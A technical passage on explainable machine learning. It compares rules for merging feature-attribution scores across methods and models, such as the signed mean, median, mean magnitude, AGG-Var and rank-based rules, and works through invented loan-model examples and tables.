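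If the five scores were independent noise of that size around zero, their mean would typically have a magnitude of $0.38/\sqrt5 \approx 0.17$, close to the 0.15 observed. Five networks are too few to establish that the scores are noise.

A near-zero mean could therefore reflect a useless feature, like $x_4$, or a feature that duplicates another, like the bank's $x_1$. Correlations between inputs help distinguish the two cases, because $x_1$ has a perfect substitute among the other inputs and $x_4$ has no substitute. Because of that substitute, the networks could have any coefficient on $x_1$.

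### Several methods on one model

Linearity in the model does not justify averaging the attributions that different methods give for a single model $F$. These attributions all explain $F$, so the averaged model is $F$ itself, and each method already has its own attribution for it. The theorem does not imply that the mean of these attributions is another attribution of $F$, or of any other model.

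In the loan model, the gradient for missed payments was −0.08 and Integrated Gradients gave +0.08. Both values are correct, but they measure different things, and their mean of 0 doesn't describe anything about the model or the applicant. If the bank recorded missed payments in tens, the gradient would be −0.8 and Integrated Gradients would still give +0.08, so the mean would change to −0.36.

Normalisation removes the units, but the methods still measure different things. Scaling each vector so that its magnitudes sum to 1 gives missed payments −0.77 under the gradient and +0.23 under Integrated Gradients. The mean is −0.27, which counts missed payments against an applicant who has none.

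Some averages on a single model have a clear meaning. The mean of Integrated Gradients attributions from two baselines is the expected attribution against a baseline drawn at random from the two. Michiels and colleagues describe Expected Gradients as this kind of average, taken over a distribution of baselines to reduce the dependence on any one of them. In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 70,000 gets +0.08 for income against the average applicant and −0.08 against the typical approved applicant. The mean of 0 is correct because her income is exactly halfway between theirs, but income made a difference in both comparisons.

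Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model $x_1x_2$, in which the two features interact. At the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients yields $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0). They regard both as valid, each for a different comparison. The mean, $(\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$, is the attribution for an even mixture of the two baselines.

An average over paths can also be legitimate. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a Shapley calculation with a fixed baseline is itself an average over $n!$ paths, each switching the $n$ features from baseline to input one at a time in a different order. Such averages satisfy the same axioms as Integrated Gradients. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley calculation gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Their mean, $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$, is therefore also a path-based attribution, with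 half its weight on the straight line and a quarter on each of the two stepwise paths.

In these cases, each vector assigns every feature a share of the difference in output between the input and a reference. A gradient measures slope instead, so averaging it with Integrated Gradients gives numbers that can't be interpreted this way.

### The squared-error argument for the mean

A different theorem supports averaging even when the methods differ. Rieger and Hansen suppose that a true attribution vector $t$ exists and compare each method's squared distance from it with that of the signed mean $\bar a$. For $L$ vectors $a_1, \dots, a_L$, write $a_l - t = (a_l - \bar a) + (\bar a - t)$ and expand the square:

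$$\frac1L\sum_{l}\|a_l - t\|^2 = \|\bar a - t\|^2 + \frac1L\sum_{l}\|a_l - \bar a\|^2 + \frac2L\,(\bar a - t)\cdot\sum_{l}(a_l - \bar a).$$

The deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the last term disappears and leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac1L\sum_{l}\|a_l - t\|^2}_{\text{average error of the methods}} = \underbrace{\|\bar a - t\|^2}_{\text{error of the mean}} + \underbrace{\frac1L\sum_{l}\|a_l - \bar a\|^2}_{\text{spread between methods}}.$$

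The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the methods' average squared error. The two are equal only if all the methods return the same vector. Rieger and Hansen interpret the spread as uncertainty about the explanation, which averaging removes.

Suppose a feature's true score is $v$ and three methods score it $(v, v, -2v)$. Their squared errors are $0$, $0$ and $9v^2$, which average $3v^2$. The mean score is 0, so its squared error is $v^2$. The squared deviations from the mean are $v^2$, $v^2$ and $4v^2$, which give a spread of $2v^2$. The theorem holds, since $3v^2 = v^2 + 2v^2$, and the mean's squared error is a third of the methods' average. But a mean of 0 implies that the feature has no effect, even though two of the three methods scored it exactly right.

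The mean has a lower squared error here than the methods do on average, because squaring makes the third method's large error dominate that average. The methods' absolute errors are $0$, $0$ and $3v$, which average to $v$, the same as the mean's error. Picking one of the three methods at random would give the correct score two times out of three, while using the mean never would.

The identity also holds whatever the true score is.

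| True score | Average squared error of the methods | Squared error of the mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | $3v^2$ | $v^2$ | $2v^2$ |
| $0$ | $2v^2$ | $0$ | $2v^2$ |
| $-2v$ | $6v^2$ | $4v^2$ | $2v^2$ |

An analyst can compute the spread from the three scores alone, and so knows the gain from averaging in advance, but not the mean's remaining error. The gain is $2v^2$ whether the merged zero is exactly right or misses a strong effect, so the theorem can't show that a particular zero is correct. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the methods share. If all three scored the feature at $-v$ when the truth was $v$, the spread would be 0 and the mean would be as wrong as each of them.

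A smaller squared error does not guarantee a better ranking either. Suppose that method 1's scores in the earlier table of four features (0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0) are the truth. The signed mean then has a squared error of 0.17, compared with an average of about 0.50 for the three methods. Yet the signed mean ranks feature A below feature B, which none of the three methods does by magnitude.

It is also unclear what $t$ would be. Rieger and Hansen present the true explanation as hypothetical, and for their normalised mean they assume that all the methods estimate it equally well. That is plausible for repeated LIME runs that differ only in their random samples, but not for the gradient and Integrated Gradients on missed payments, where −0.08 and +0.08 are exact values of different quantities.

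Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, remove the need for a true explanation. They prove the decomposition for any quality measure of the form

$$Q(a) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\gamma_1 a - \gamma_2\|^2,$$

where $\gamma_1$ extracts some information from the attribution vector and $\gamma_2$ is the desired answer. One such measure is infidelity, a test of faithfulness. It multiplies each feature's score by the amount by which a random perturbation changes that feature, adds up the products and compares the total with the measured change in the model's output. For non-negative weights $w_l$ that sum to 1 and the weighted mean $a^w = \sum_l w_l a_l$, the theorem becomes

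$$Q(a^w) = \sum_l w_l\,Q(a_l) - \mathbb{E}\sum_l w_l\,\|\gamma_1(a_l - a^w)\|^2.$$

Decker and colleagues relate it to a decomposition that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 for ensembles of predictive models.

The target is now measurable, but averaging can still cancel a real effect. If lowering the feature by one unit lowers the output by $v$, the scores $(v, v, -2v)$ have infidelities of $0$, $0$ and $9v^2$, and equal weights again produce a merged score of 0, with an infidelity of $v^2$. Decker and colleagues instead choose the weights that minimise the quality measure, which in this example would exclude the third method and return $v$. In their setting, scores lie between 0 and 1, so opposite signs can't occur, but the algebra also works for signed scores.

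### Completeness survives the signed mean

Completeness is easier to check than accuracy, because it needs only the model's outputs. If each vector $l$ satisfies it for its model $F_l$ and baseline $x'_l$, then adding up the signed mean over all features gives

$$\sum_j \bar a_j = \frac1L\sum_l\sum_j a_{l,j} = \frac1L\sum_l\bigl[F_l(x) - F_l(x'_l)\bigr].$$

With one model and one baseline, the merged scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. With several models and a shared baseline, they sum to the same difference for the averaged model. In the two-model example, the merged scores of 0 and 2 sum to 2, which is how much each model's output at the input exceeds its output at the baseline.

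With one model and two baselines, the averaged attributions sum to the model's output minus the mean of the two baseline outputs. For the original loan applicant, the attributions sum to +0.05 with one baseline and −0.26 with the other, which average to −0.105. This equals her score of 0.65 minus 0.755, the mean of the baseline outputs 0.60 and 0.91.

This is useful only if the methods divide the same kind of total. LRP scores sum to the output itself. Averaging them with this applicant's Integrated Gradients scores would give merged scores that sum to $(0.65 + 0.05)/2 = 0.35$, which is neither her score nor its distance from the average.

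Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so it can't reveal cancellation in a single feature. For example, the scores (1, 1) and (0, 2) both satisfy it when the required total is 2.

Taking absolute values breaks completeness whenever a vector contains both signs. If the positive scores sum to $P$ and the magnitudes of the negative ones sum to $N$, the signed total is $P - N$ and the total magnitude is $P + N$. For the loan applicant compared with the average, $P = 0.20$ and $N = 0.15$. Her signed scores sum to 0.05, as completeness requires, but their magnitudes sum to 0.35. Dividing the magnitudes by 7 would restore the total, but it would give income a score of 0.017 when its actual effect on her score was 0.12.

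Taking absolute values also breaks linearity. In the two-model example, the mean magnitudes are 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. These would be the correct attributions for the model $x_1 + 2x_2$, but that model outputs 3 for an applicant for whom both of the bank's models output 2. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) keeps separate positive and negative scores for each feature. It proves linearity only for the difference between the two scores, in which opposite effects can cancel, because linearity was defined for methods with a single score per feature.

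### Net direction, magnitude and agreement

The mean magnitude does not satisfy completeness or linearity because it measures something different from the signed mean. People use merged scores to answer at least three questions.

*Net direction* is how far, and in which direction, a feature moves the output on balance. The signed mean measures it, and a bank that uses the averaged model needs it to explain a decision. *Magnitude* is the size of the feature's scores in the individual explanations, ignoring sign. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's models respond to postal code needs the mean magnitude, because the signed mean can be zero even when every model responds strongly. *Agreement* is whether the feature has the same sign across the explanations, which a loan officer would want to know before telling an applicant that her income helped her.

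| Three scores for one feature | Signed mean | Mean magnitude | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0,\ 0,\ 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | none |
| $v,\ v,\ -2v$ | $0$ | $\tfrac43 v$ | two positive, one negative |
| $2v,\ -2v,\ 0$ | $0$ | $\tfrac43 v$ | one positive, one negative |
| $\tfrac43 v,\ \tfrac43 v,\ \tfrac43 v$ | $\tfrac43 v$ | $\tfrac43 v$ | three positive |

The top three rows have the same signed mean, and the bottom three have the same mean magnitude. The two means together determine the net-to-gross ratio, which separates complete cancellation from full agreement. But the ratio is 0 for both $(v, v, -2v)$ and $(2v, -2v, 0)$, so one has to count the signs to see that most of the explanations are positive in the first but not in the second.

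Laberge and colleagues report that Shaikhina and colleagues publish the variance of the scores beside the averaged attribution as a measure of uncertainty. The variance can't replace the count, because it reflects differences in size as well as in sign. Scores of 1 and 5 have a variance of 4, as do scores of −2 and 2, but only the first two have the same sign.

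## Rules that keep magnitude, and what each gives up

The signed mean measures only net direction, so researchers who want a merged score to reflect magnitude or agreement have replaced it with other formulas. The table applies nine rules, including the signed mean, to the invented scores for features A to D, without normalisation.

| Merging rule | A: 0.4, 0.4, −0.8 | B: 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | C: 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | D: 0, 0, 0 |
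|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Largest magnitude | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean magnitude | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Root mean square | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Majority sign × mean magnitude | +0.53 | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| AGG-Var, with constant 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Average magnitude rank (1 = most important) | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |

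### Median, weights and extremes

Bhatt and colleagues derive both the mean and the median by choosing the merged vector closest to all the given ones. For each feature, the signed mean minimizes the sum of squared differences, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute differences. For feature A, a merged score of 0 gives a smaller sum of squared differences than 0.4 does (0.96 against 1.44), but a larger sum of absolute differences (1.6 against 1.2).

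The median therefore gives A a score of 0.4, and would even if method 3 had scored A at −800. But it still gives 0 for the pair $(v, -v)$, because any number between $-v$ and $v$ has the same total distance from the two scores and the convention is to take the midpoint. The median is also unstable near an even split. If five of ten explanations score a feature at $v$ and five at $-v$, the median is 0, but if one of them changes sign, it jumps to $v$ or $-v$.

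The median also breaks completeness. The vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) each sum to 2, but each feature's median is 1, so the medians sum to 3.

Unequal weights don't prevent cancellation either. Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, explain a prediction by merging the attributions of the training points that influenced it most. They compute

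$$\sum_j \frac{\rho_j}{\rho}\,g^j,$$

where $g^j$ is the attribution vector of training point $j$, $\rho_j$ is its influence on the prediction and $\rho$ is the sum of the influences. This is still a signed mean, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. If method 3 has weight $w$ in the table, A's merged score is $0.4(1-w) - 0.8w = 0.4 - 1.2w$. It is +0.16 at $w = 0.2$, 0 at $w = 1/3$ and −0.20 at $w = 0.5$. Whenever a feature has scores of both signs, some choice of weights cancels them. Decker and colleagues choose the weights by optimisation, which moves the point of cancellation but does not remove it.

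*NormEnsembleXAI* compares the mean with the maximum, the minimum and the largest magnitude. The maximum of A's scores is 0.4. If the bank explained refusal instead of approval, A's scores would be −0.4, −0.4 and 0.8, and the maximum would be 0.8, twice as large for the same decision. The largest magnitude is 0.8 either way, but it depends entirely on one method. It also rises as explanations are added. If the scores are normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$, the largest of ten typically has a magnitude of about $1.8s$, and the largest of a hundred about $2.7s$.

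*WISCA* also considers the harmonic and geometric means and notes that neither works properly on zero or negative scores. The harmonic mean divides $L$ by the sum of the reciprocals. For A, that gives $3/(2.5 + 2.5 - 1.25) = 0.8$, twice the size of either positive score. For $(v, v, -v/2)$, the reciprocals sum to zero, so the formula divides by zero. The geometric mean of $(v, -v)$ is the square root of a negative number.

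### Mean magnitude and root mean square

The simplest way to stop opposite signs from cancelling is to average the absolute values of the attributions, which gives the mean magnitude. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, reports that some genomics researchers train a model on each of several overlapping parts of the data, compute SHAP values each time and average their absolute values to get a "robust" importance for each feature. Other studies that Bensmail cites rank genes by their mean attribution across models.

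The root mean square squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root:

$$q_j = \sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{l} a_{l,j}^2}.$$

The root mean square gives A 0.57. Squaring gives large scores more weight, so the root mean square and the mean magnitude can rank features differently. A feature that three methods score 0, 0 and 0.9 has a mean magnitude of 0.30 and a root mean square of 0.52. A feature that all three score 0.4 has 0.40 under both rules. The mean magnitude therefore ranks the second feature higher, while the root mean square ranks the first higher, even though only one method gives it any importance.

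Both rules lose the sign, so the loan officer would learn that A matters but not whether it helped the applicant. Neither rule distinguishes A from a feature with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. *Beyond single-model XAI* prefers the signed mean partly because the merged scores can still be positive or negative.

Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, object that heatmaps of the mean magnitude tend to be dense, with some importance almost everywhere. People usually want an explanation to pick out a few features. The mean magnitude is zero only if every score is zero. This prevents false zeros, but it also gives a small positive score to any feature that even one method gave a nonzero score.

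### Variance

To obtain sparser maps, Bertolini and colleagues compute one heatmap for each component of a network's internal representation and merge the heatmaps by taking their variance. The variance is large where the components' scores differ. For the scores $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$, the signed mean is 0 and the variance is 2/3. For $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, the mean is 3/4 and the variance is only 1/4. These values use their divisor, $n-1$. Dividing by $n$ would give 1/2 and 3/16.

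When the scores are several explanations of one prediction, the variance measures their disagreement, not the feature's importance. It gives A 0.32 but B 0, although all three methods gave B the same positive score. C gets 0.007, although the methods agree that it is important. A feature that every explanation scored at exactly 10 would also get 0, like D. The variance therefore avoids a false zero for features whose scores conflict, but can give one to important features whose scores agree.

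The signed mean and the variance have complementary blind spots, and the root mean square combines them:

$$q_j^2 = \bar a_j^2 + \sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance with divisor $L$. For A this is $0.32 = 0 + 0.32$. For C it is $0.167 = 0.160 + 0.007$. A's entire root mean square comes from disagreement and almost all of C's comes from the signed mean, but the square root of the total no longer shows the difference.

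### Restoring a sign by majority

A rule can keep the magnitude and still report a direction by multiplying the mean magnitude by the sign that most explanations share. Two of the three methods give A a positive score, so its merged score is +0.53. That is higher than either positive score because the magnitude of method 3's −0.8 is included in the mean. A more negative score from method 3 would make the merged score even higher. If method 3 had scored A at −8, the result would be +2.93.

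The rule is undefined when the vote is tied, as it is for $(v, -v)$. When the vote is close, a tiny change in one method's score can flip the sign of the merged score. The scores $(v, 0.01v, -2v)$ have two positive signs and merge to about $+v$, but if the middle score falls to $-0.01v$, the merged score becomes about $-v$. The same change moves the signed mean by less than $0.01v$.

The size of the majority doesn't affect the score either. Ten explanations that split six to four produce the same merged score as ten that agree, if their magnitudes are the same.

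### Dividing by the disagreement

Rieger and Hansen propose two rules for heatmaps. AGG-Mean is the signed mean after normalisation. AGG-Var divides it by the standard deviation of the methods' scores, with a constant $\epsilon$ added to keep the division stable:

$$\text{AGG-Var}_j = \frac{\bar a_j}{\sigma_j + \epsilon}.$$

The rule is meant to give less relevance to parts of an image on which the methods disagree. B's standard deviation is zero, so without $\epsilon$ its score would be 0.1/0.

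AGG-Var still gives a fully cancelled feature a score of zero, since zero divided by any positive number is zero. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, A gets $0/0.67 = 0$, B gets $0.1/0.1 = 1$ and C gets $0.4/0.18 = 2.20$. A partly cancelled feature scores even lower relative to a feature the methods agree on than it does under the signed mean, because conflicting scores both shrink the numerator and increase the denominator. If method 3 had scored A at −0.7, the signed mean would be 0.033, a third of B's. The standard deviation would be 0.52, and AGG-Var would give A $0.033/0.62 = 0.05$, about a twentieth of B's score.

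The effect of the denominator depends on $\epsilon$. In their ImageNet experiments, Rieger and Hansen set $\epsilon$ to ten times the mean standard deviation over the whole dataset. In units of that mean, the denominator is 10 for a pixel on which the methods agree perfectly and 11 for a pixel with average disagreement. Average disagreement therefore shrinks a pixel's attribution by only about 9%, and AGG-Var is close to a rescaled AGG-Mean except where disagreement is far above average. Tests at this setting provide little evidence of how AGG-Var behaves with a small $\epsilon$.

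### Merging ranks instead of scores

LIME and SHAP use different units, but an analyst can avoid this problem by ranking the features under each method and merging the rankings. *WISCA* describes a relative-position rule, which averages each feature's rank across the lists, and a voting rule, which counts how often a feature appears among the top $N$. The genomics studies in Bensmail's survey use a similar count to select genes that recur across many models.

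Average ranks and vote counts can depend on whether the methods rank features by signed score or by magnitude. By magnitude, A is second in method 1, ties with C for first in method 2 and is first in method 3. Its average rank is $(2 + 1.5 + 1)/3 = 1.5$, the same as C's. If the methods rank from highest signed score to lowest, method 3 puts A last because its score of −0.8 is the lowest. A's average rank falls to 2.5, barely ahead of B's 2.67. With two votes per method, A gets three votes by magnitude but only two by signed score, because method 3 gives B the vote that should have gone to A.

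Ranking features by magnitude prevents A's scores from cancelling but discards the sign and size of every score. B would keep its average rank of 3 if its scores rose from 0.1 to 0.29 in every method. D gets rank 4 rather than 0, so the merged list doesn't show that D had no effect. Even if all the features were irrelevant, one would still come first.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, weight the methods unequally when combining LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors returns a rule, such as "debt below 30% of income", under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. The rule has no signed scores, so Chatterjee and colleagues give each feature an importance of one minus the share of the data that satisfies its condition. If 20% of applicants have debt below 30% of income, debt gets 0.8. A signed mean would be meaningless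 here because Anchors has no negative scores, and ranks are a natural common scale.

They then evaluate each method's explanation on complexity, faithfulness and stability and turn the results into weights. TOPSIS, one of the formulas they try, imagines an ideal method that has the best result on every criterion and a worst one that has the poorest. If a method lies at distance $S^+$ from the ideal and $S^-$ from the worst, its weight is

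$$\frac{S^-}{S^+ + S^-}.$$

A method that was best on everything would get weight 1, and one that was worst on everything would get 0 and have no influence.

To combine the lists, Chatterjee and colleagues replace each rank with the inverse of its square, so first place is worth 1, second place 1/4 and third place 1/9. This favours features that at least one method ranks first. With two equally weighted methods, a feature ranked first by one and third by the other gets 1.11 points, while a feature ranked second by both gets 0.50, although each has an average rank of 2. When methods disagree only about the direction of a feature's effect, as they do for A, this is an advantage over averaging scores.

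The Kemeny-Young rule from voting theory, which Bhatt and colleagues mention, is another way to merge lists. It chooses the order that reverses the fewest pairwise comparisons. In the table, the methods disagree only about A and C. Method 1 ranks C higher, method 3 ranks A higher and method 2 ranks them equally, so both orders are equally good and this rule also produces a tie. If methods 1 and 3 have different weights, the rule follows the one with the larger weight.

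### A rank rule with a penalty for conflict

Vascotto and colleagues designed a rank rule specifically for cases such as $(v, v, -2v)$. It ranks by magnitude, so opposite signs can't cancel, and then adds a penalty for features on which the methods disagree about the sign. For feature $j$ the merged score is

$$e_j = \frac{\sum_l r_{l,j}\,w_{l,j}}{\sum_l w_{l,j}}\,(1 + 0.15\,n_j),$$

where $r_{l,j}$ is the feature's rank in method $l$, with 1 for the largest magnitude, $w_{l,j}$ is a weight and $n_j$ is the number of methods in conflict about the sign. A lower $e_j$ means a more important feature. The final output is the order of the features, without signs.

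The weights are

$$w_{l,j} = \frac{\sigma(\mathbf a_l)}{\sqrt{|\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf a_l)|\cdot|a_{l,j}|}},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over all the features in method $l$'s vector. Multiplying a method's scores by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the weights don't depend on the method's units and the vectors need no normalisation. A small score gets a large weight. Vascotto and colleagues intend this, because methods often return scores that are close to zero but not exactly zero, and a large weight on a poor rank moves such a feature towards the bottom of the list.

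The next table gives worked values for features A to C. It leaves out D because D's zero scores would make the weights infinite. The standard deviations use a divisor of 3, tied features each get the average of their ranks, and $n_j$ is the number of methods in the minority.

| | Mean of vector | Standard deviation | A: rank, weight | B: rank, weight | C: rank, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2, 0.47 | 3, 0.93 | 1, 0.42 |
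| Method 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.5, 0.41 | 3, 0.82 | 1.5, 0.41 |
| Method 3 | −0.13 | 0.48 | 1, 1.46 | 3, 4.14 | 2, 2.39 |
| Weighted average rank | | | 1.29 | 3.00 | 1.81 |
| After the penalty | | | 1.48 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

For A, the weighted average is

$$\frac{2(0.47) + 1.5(0.41) + 1(1.46)}{0.47 + 0.41 + 1.46} \approx 1.29,$$

and one dissenting method raises it by 15% to 1.48. A is still the most important feature, where the signed mean had tied it with D for last place.

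The order of A and C, however, depends on the weights. With equal weights, both would have an average rank of 1.5, and the penalty would move A to 1.73, behind C. A comes first because method 3, which ranks it first, has 63% of the total weight for A and 74% for C. Method 3 has this much weight because its negative score for A nearly cancels its positive scores for B and C. The mean of its vector is therefore close to zero, and the formula divides by the square root of that mean.

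The weights are undefined if the mean is exactly zero, and very large if it is close to zero. For a method that satisfies completeness, the mean is zero whenever the model's output equals its output at the baseline. If the loan applicant's debt had an attribution of −0.20 instead of −0.15 against the average applicant, her attributions would sum to zero and her weights would be undefined. Vascotto and colleagues merge DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP. LRP scores sum to the output itself, not to its difference from the baseline output, so LRP would tend to lose influence on predictions close to the baseline output.

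Zero scores also leave the weights undefined, and they are common. All three methods give a score of zero to any input whose value is zero. A categorical feature such as employment type often enters a network as several inputs, one for each category, with all but one of them zero. Vascotto and colleagues merge these inputs back into one feature before ranking, which removes most of the zeros. Numerical features can still score zero, as years at address does when an applicant's value matches the baseline. An analyst who implements the rule has to handle these cases, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator or placing the feature last.

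The rule keeps opposite signs from cancelling, but it also lets a single near-zero score outweigh the other methods' scores. Suppose three methods score ten features, and their score vectors have the same mean and standard deviation. Two methods score a feature at 0.5 and rank it first, and the third scores it at 0.0005 and ranks it last. The third method's weight is $\sqrt{0.5/0.0005} \approx 32$ times as large as each of the others, so the merged rank is about 9.5 out of 10, even though no signs conflict and the signed mean would be 0.33.

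Two details of the definition also affect the result. Vascotto and colleagues describe $n_j$ as the number of methods that disagree on the sign. If two scores are positive and one is negative, that could mean only the method with the negative score or all three methods. Counting all three would multiply A's weighted rank by 1.45, giving 1.87 and putting A behind C. They also define the ranking as the indices that would sort the magnitudes, but the formula requires each feature's position in the sorted list. For method 1, the sorted order is C, A, B, so the indices are (3, 1, 2), while the ranks of A, B and C are (2, 3, 1).

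The penalty depends on the number of dissenters, not their share. If the dissenters are the methods in the minority, the penalty is at most 15% with three methods but can reach 75% with ten. An analyst who adds methods would therefore need a smaller penalty per dissenter to keep the same balance between importance and agreement.

### The noise floor

The main objection to keeping magnitude is that noise has magnitude too. Suppose a feature has no effect and its scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. The signed mean of $L$ independent scores shrinks as $s/\sqrt L$. The expected magnitude of each score is

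$$\mathbb E|a| = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80s,$$

and the average of any number of such magnitudes has the same expected value. Additional explanations make the mean magnitude settle more closely around $0.80s$, but they don't bring it any nearer to zero. The root mean square similarly settles at $s$ and the variance at $s^2$.

This floor can make a useless feature score as high as an important one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the useless feature's mean magnitude is about 0.40, the same as C's. The signed mean over a hundred explanations would easily distinguish them, since it would be within about 0.05 of zero for the noise and 0.40 for a feature with scores like C's. In the simulation by Laberge and colleagues, the input $x_4$ has a root mean square of 0.38 even though it is irrelevant.

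The floor also hides weak effects. If a feature's true score is $0.5s$ and every measured score adds noise of standard deviation $s$, the expected magnitude is $0.90s$, compared with $0.80s$ from noise alone, so it is hard to tell from magnitudes whether the feature had any effect. The signed mean of a hundred scores would be about $0.5s$, which is five times its typical error of $0.1s$.

The objection is strongest for repeated runs of one method, such as LIME with different random samples, where the differences are sampling error. It is much weaker for the duplicated income column $x_1$, whose attributions of 1 and −1 under two networks were both exact, so averaging them with their signs removed no error. The mean magnitude of 1 matched how strongly each network responded to that input.

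When attributions differ both from noise between runs and from real differences between methods or models, an analyst can therefore merge them in two steps. She first takes the signed mean over repeated runs of the same method on the same model, then the mean magnitude over the methods or models. With a hundred LIME runs per model, the first step lowers the noise floor from $0.80s$ to $0.08s$ and keeps the real differences between models. This requires repeated runs of the same measurement, because no formula can separate noise from real differences when each model supplies only one noisy vector.

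### Reporting several numbers

If noise and strong effects in opposite directions produce the same distribution of attributions, no single summary score can be near zero for the noise and large for the strong effects. The alternative is to report the signed mean, the mean magnitude and the count of each sign together. The next table gives their expected values for four kinds of feature, each with a hundred explanations.

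| Feature | Signed mean | Mean magnitude | Positive signs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady effect of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Effect of 0.25 with noise of standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 69 |
| No effect, noise of standard deviation 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 50 |
| +0.4 in fifty models, −0.4 in the other fifty | 0 | 0.40 | 50 |

The four features look nearly alike by mean magnitude alone. The signed mean and the signs separate the steady effect and the weak effect from the rest. A loan officer who saw the second row would know that the feature probably counted in the applicant's favour, but that about a third of the explanations disagreed.

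The last two rows are identical, so even three numbers aren't enough to tell noise from two groups of models that use a feature in opposite ways. The analyst can tell them apart by looking at the individual scores, because noise produces many values near zero and the divided models produce none. The analyst can also repeat the explanation on one model. If the sign changes from run to run, the score is noise, and if it stays the same, that model uses the feature in that direction.

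Sign counts and net-to-gross ratios need to be compared with chance. For pure noise across $L$ explanations, the ratio is typically about $1/\sqrt L$, so a feature that did nothing would be expected to give a ratio of about 0.3 from ten explanations. The same ratio from a hundred explanations would be strong evidence of a net effect. With three explanations, the signs split two to one by chance 75% of the time.

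An analyst may also want to know whether whole explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes measures that Krishna and colleagues introduced for comparing pairs of explanations. One of them, signed rank agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that have both the same rank by magnitude and the same sign in the two vectors. For the top two features in methods 1 and 3, it is 0. A changes both rank and sign while C changes only rank, but both count equally as mismatches, so a low value doesn't show whether the methods disagree about direction.

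*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a reliability score to publish beside the explanation of each prediction. For $k$ models that make the same predictions, it is the average correlation $\rho$ between the attribution vectors of every pair of models:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\varphi_i(x), \varphi_j(x)\bigr).$$

The paper calls this a heuristic without formal statistical guarantees and warns that its thresholds may not carry over to other settings. It defends the score by arguing that presenting one model's explanation as the only correct one is worse. The score also depends on whether the vectors keep their signs. If we treat the three methods in the table as three models and use Spearman's rank correlation, $R$ is 0.48 for the signed scores and 0.90 for the magnitudes. The gap indicates conflict about direction, but we have to look at the individual features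 to see that the conflict is about A.

Reporting more numbers makes an explanation less useful to a loan applicant, who wants reasons and not a table of statistics. The bank can keep all the numbers for its analysts and tell the applicant only about features whose sign is stable. Laberge and colleagues take a related approach with partial orders, which keep only the comparisons that hold in every model.

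### Properties of the merging rules

The table compares the rules on five properties. A rule keeps completeness if the merged scores sum to the required total whenever each vector does, for the same model and baseline. It suppresses noise if the merged score of a pure-noise feature shrinks towards zero, or towards last place, as the number of explanations grows. It rewards agreement if features with the same magnitudes score higher when their signs agree. Rank rules have no zero score, so the table's first property doesn't apply to them.

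| Merging rule | Zero only if all scores are zero | Keeps sign | Keeps completeness | Suppresses noise | Rewards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean, equal or fixed weights | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Median | no | yes | no | yes | partly: a minority may have no effect |
| Largest magnitude | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Mean magnitude | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Root mean square | yes | no | no | no | no |
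| Variance | no | no | no | no | no: agreement lowers it |
| Majority sign × mean magnitude | yes, but undefined in a tie | yes, except in a tie | no | no | no |
| AGG-Var | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Average magnitude rank | does not apply | no | no | no | no |
| Rank rule of Vascotto and colleagues | does not apply | no | no | only through the sign penalty | yes |

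## Experiments on one model: what tests of merged explanations show

Averaging loses magnitude only when explanations give a feature opposite signs, so how much it loses in practice depends on how often that happens. After interviewing data scientists, Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in 2022 with six explanation methods, four datasets and eight predictive models, ranging from logistic regression to image networks. They found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. One of their measures, sign agreement, is the share of two explanations' top $k$ features that appear in both lists with the same sign.

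Sign agreement can be low even when few signs conflict. In the invented table of features A to D, method 1 gives C the largest magnitude and method 3 gives it to A, so their sign agreement for $k = 1$ is 0, although both give C a positive score. For $k = 2$, both select A and C, and the sign agreement is 0.5 because their signs for A differ. The measure also ignores size. The scores (0.4, 0.4, −0.8) and (0.4, 0.4, −0.01) have the same pattern of signs, but the net-to-gross ratio is 0 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

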